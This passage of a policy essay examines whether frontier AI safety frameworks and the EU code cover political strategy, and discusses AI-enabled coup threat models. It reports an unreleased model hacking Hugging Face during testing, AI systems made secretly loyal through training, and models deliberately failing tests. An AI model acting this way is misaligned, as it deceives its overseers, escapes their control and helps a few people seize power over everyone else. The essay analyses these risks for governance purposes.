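A better test would allow for these differences. CSIS recommends comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can accomplish with and without a model. For political strategy, a tester could recruit students and experienced party managers, give half of each group access to the model, and have them all try to pass the water bill against human opponents. If the model helped only the students, it would mostly be a cheap substitute for advice that parties can already buy. If it also made the party managers much better, it would give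 even well-connected users something they can't easily get elsewhere, and the case for strong safeguards would be much more compelling.

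## How developers, regulators and researchers treat political strategy

If a developer ran that trial and found that its model made experienced party managers much better at winning votes, the result would not automatically trigger any action under the safety frameworks of Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Both companies commit to extra safeguards when a model crosses certain capability thresholds, but neither has a threshold for political strategy.

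Capability thresholds can greatly change how a developer handles a model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 after finding that it might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. The company also introduced monitoring that samples everything its most capable models write in certain kinds of training and use, partly because another unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, and OpenAI wants it to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published that September, confirmed that Astra met the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

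### Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested its models for persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning, but not for political strategy. Its current policy, version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), relies mainly on critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. The company has set these levels for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research.

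The manipulation level, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in September 2025 and still calls exploratory, is the closest to political strategy. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" through its interactions with people, and if the expected result is severe additional harm compared with a world without generative AI.

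Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, the company assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level for manipulation, the company must write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept that argument before the company releases the model to the public. Possible safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring accounts and verifying users' identities.

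A model could be superb at political strategy without reaching Google DeepMind's manipulation level. The model that wrote the prime minister a memo on winning the farmers' votes didn't manipulate the prime minister, who already wanted to pass the bill, and it never interacted with the farmers. Google DeepMind treats the risk from a model that reaches none of its levels as acceptable, reasoning that such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to serious harm. That reasoning fails if political strategy can cause serious harm and none of the levels covers it. The company does say it keeps looking for other areas of risk.

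The company's research on manipulation has the same gap. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers measured each participant's views on a topic, then randomly assigned participants to material without AI, a model that steered them without being explicitly told to manipulate, or a model explicitly told to manipulate. Afterwards they measured participants' views again and tested whether their behaviour had changed.

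In finance, participants made simulated investments, and in health they chose between dietary supplements. The models were least effective at manipulating people about health. Success in one subject did not predict success in another, so these results may be a poor guide to how well a model would manipulate senior politicians. The models used manipulative tactics most often when the researchers told them to. King cautions that these laboratory results do not necessarily predict real-world behaviour.

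These studies measure whether a model can influence the person it is talking to, but not whether it can predict how that person's rivals will respond or choose whom to approach first. Researchers could test these skills by giving several participants conflicting aims and letting them make deals with one another. King plans to study how models' ability to act on their own affects manipulation, which could bring the research closer to political strategy.

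### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Version 2 (OpenAI, 2025) no longer tracks persuasion. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and has a second list of capabilities that need more research, such as deliberately failing tests. Political strategy is on neither list. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety experts, with some praising its clearer categories and others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voicing concern.

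OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five criteria below. The company has not published an assessment of political strategy against them, so the answers are inferences.

| OpenAI's criterion | Does political strategy meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: AI could lead to severe harm by an identifiable route | Probably, if the user already controls a party or part of an army |
| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for harm | Only partly, since forecasting scores measure prediction and not planning |
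| Severe: thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A civil war could qualify, but a bloodless coup might not |
| Net new: people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021, at the same scale and cost | Doubtful for advice that a good consultant could give, likelier for superhuman advice |
| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it | Often not, but a ruler whom nobody can remove would qualify |

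The severity criterion matters most here because OpenAI counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, while Shevlane et al. also count social and political disruption. A president's use of a model to cancel elections without killing anyone might therefore fall outside OpenAI's definition, however much power the public lost.

OpenAI handles persuasion outside the framework by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying and investigating misuse. These rules could also apply to some political strategists, but they depend on what a customer is doing, not on how capable the model is, so they would not require OpenAI to delay a release because of a high political strategy score.

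OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, is for complying with laws in California and the European Union. It does cover harmful manipulation, including influence operations and election interference. OpenAI sets three capability tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. The company argues that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing beforehand.

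That argument is reasonable for propaganda, because a thousand fake accounts leave evidence. It is weaker for political strategy, because a plotter may need only a few conversations with the model, and those could look much like an ordinary political consultant's work. Testing before release would at least show how much help the plotter could get.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so its categories may change. Constantin attributes the rewrite to hacking and the Hugging Face breach, so there is little reason to expect a new category for political strategy.

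Anthropic relies heavily on published risk reports. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out what these reports should contain and how outside reviewers should examine them. Since version 3.2, Anthropic has also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an external review. Political strategy does not appear in any of the policy's section headings, so readers may need the latest risk report as well as the policy to learn how Anthropic would respond to a positive result.

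### The European Union's Code of Practice

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, comes closer to covering political strategy. It is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. The code does not name political strategy, but three of its provisions are relevant:

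- **Harmful manipulation** is a specified systemic risk, and includes manipulating high-stakes decision-makers. Developers who sign the code must assess this risk for every model that the safety chapter covers, using scenarios and tests, and decide whether it is acceptable.
- **Concentration of power** is an example of a wider risk. Developers must consider whether their model could pose it on a systemic scale. If they conclude that it could, they must assess and manage it much as they would a specified risk.
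- **"Long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising"** is a capability that can be a source of systemic risk. Developers must take such capabilities into account when they analyse risks, but they don't have to set a separate threshold for this one.

So a developer whose model does well on a political strategy evaluation would have to ask whether the model could help someone concentrate power. If the developer decides that it could, the code requires a full assessment. But the developer may well decide that the risk is too remote or depends too much on circumstances outside the model.

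OpenAI's governance framework, which is also the public summary of how the company follows the code, lists hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control as systemic risks, but not concentration of power. Its description of manipulation emphasises public opinion and democratic processes and doesn't mention high-stakes decision-makers, so a plan to win over six generals would fit more easily under the EU's wording than under OpenAI's.

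### Where researchers still use the category

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that collects risks from many published lists, names political strategy in subdomain 7.2, on AI with dangerous capabilities. This is evidence that researchers still recognise the category, but not that they have studied it separately. In a 2026 Delphi study, 272 experts rated a group of dangerous capabilities together, so the ratings don't show whether they were worried about political strategy or mainly about, say, bioweapons.

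*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the near future of AI, treats political strategy more distinctly, tracking how good its AI systems are at politics separately from forecasting, hacking and other skills. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, was also one of the 2023 paper's 21 authors. The scenario's AI systems are imaginary, so their ratings are no substitute for a test.

### AI-enabled coups

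Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest later argument for worrying about political strategy. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They consider leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try.

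Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can resign or leak information. If AI systems replaced these people and obeyed only one leader, that leader would need far fewer supporters. The systems might also be secretly loyal to someone else, such as a company executive who had arranged this during training.

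A third danger is that a few people might get exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to design weapons or hack military systems. They could also attempt a more traditional takeover, using the AI to devise political strategy, produce propaganda and look for loopholes in the constitution. A head of state could ask it for advice on getting loyal AI systems into the army.

Unlike the first two dangers, exclusive access does not require AI systems in important institutions such as the army, so a group could use AI to plan a takeover before any army had replaced its soldiers with robots. The group would still need people to carry out the plan, so a model that can work out who would cooperate is especially valuable at that stage.

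Forethought considers AI that surpasses the best human experts. It estimates that a company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies if AI systems become as computationally efficient as the human brain by 2030. A plotter with a million copies could assign 10,000 to each member of a 100-seat legislature.

Ten thousand copies studying the farmers' leader would probably learn little more than a hundred would, because much of what matters is private. Analysis can't show for certain whether a general will keep a promise made at dinner, for example. But the plotters could still gain a lot from a smaller team that considers every legislator at once, works through the night and never leaks to journalists.

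Another possible objection is that if several companies have similarly capable models, a plotter's opponents can get good advice too. Forethought agrees that the risk would be much higher with a single leading project, but argues that company executives and senior officials could still exploit their positions when there are several. This argument seems right for a surprise takeover, where opponents may not know they need advice until it is too late, but it is less convincing for a slow struggle over laws and elections, where each side has time to respond.

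The argument about exclusive access also exposes a weakness in Google DeepMind's framework. Google DeepMind judges that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, are enough to deal with insiders who might exploit the dangerous capabilities it tracks as misuse risks. It requires a safety case for manipulation before releasing a model to outsiders, but not before using it within the company.

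Background checks may stop a company from hiring a spy, but they do little about a chief executive who can decide who gets access. Forethought recommends security that holds up even against senior executives, and wants several independent organisations to have access to the most capable systems. It also recommends that developers make rules against helping with coups and audit their models for secret loyalties.

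Google DeepMind's judgement about insider misuse may still be right for its current models. It covers weapons, hacking and manipulation at this stage, while the coup scenarios involve far more capable AI. But it is not evidence that the same controls would work for political strategy. The company already requires safeguards for risky internal uses of models that reach its AI research levels, so it could apply a similar rule to models that are very good at political strategy.

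### Why the frameworks leave political strategy out

Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI explains in its framework why it leaves out political strategy. Their stated reasons concern persuasion and manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not meet the framework's criteria, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for manipulation, but argues against very costly security for it because manipulation tends to cause harm more slowly than some other capabilities and society can defend itself.

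The slowness of the harm is therefore a plausible reason for leaving out political strategy, but not a sufficient one. The harm also isn't always slow. Taking over a party may take years, but a coup can succeed in one night, and the winners may then be very hard to remove.

Both companies track biology and cybersecurity, which have many legitimate uses, so the legitimate uses of political strategy would be a weak reason not to track it too. It is harder to decide which political requests a model should refuse. That complicates the design of safeguards, but it doesn't justify failing to measure how capable the model is.

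The lack of an agreed threshold is a better explanation. OpenAI can ask whether a model would let a novice make a known biological weapon. For political strategy, a developer could measure how much a model helps novices and party managers, but nobody has established how much help would make a coup significantly more likely. Even so, Google DeepMind published a threshold for manipulation while describing research on the subject as nascent, so it could publish one for political strategy too.

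The companies may also believe that their work on manipulation already covers political harm. OpenAI's governance framework classes election interference as manipulation, and the EU's code does the same with attempts to manipulate powerful decision-makers. That approach makes sense for a model that floods a country with propaganda, but it would probably miss one that privately tells a general which colonels won't oppose a coup.
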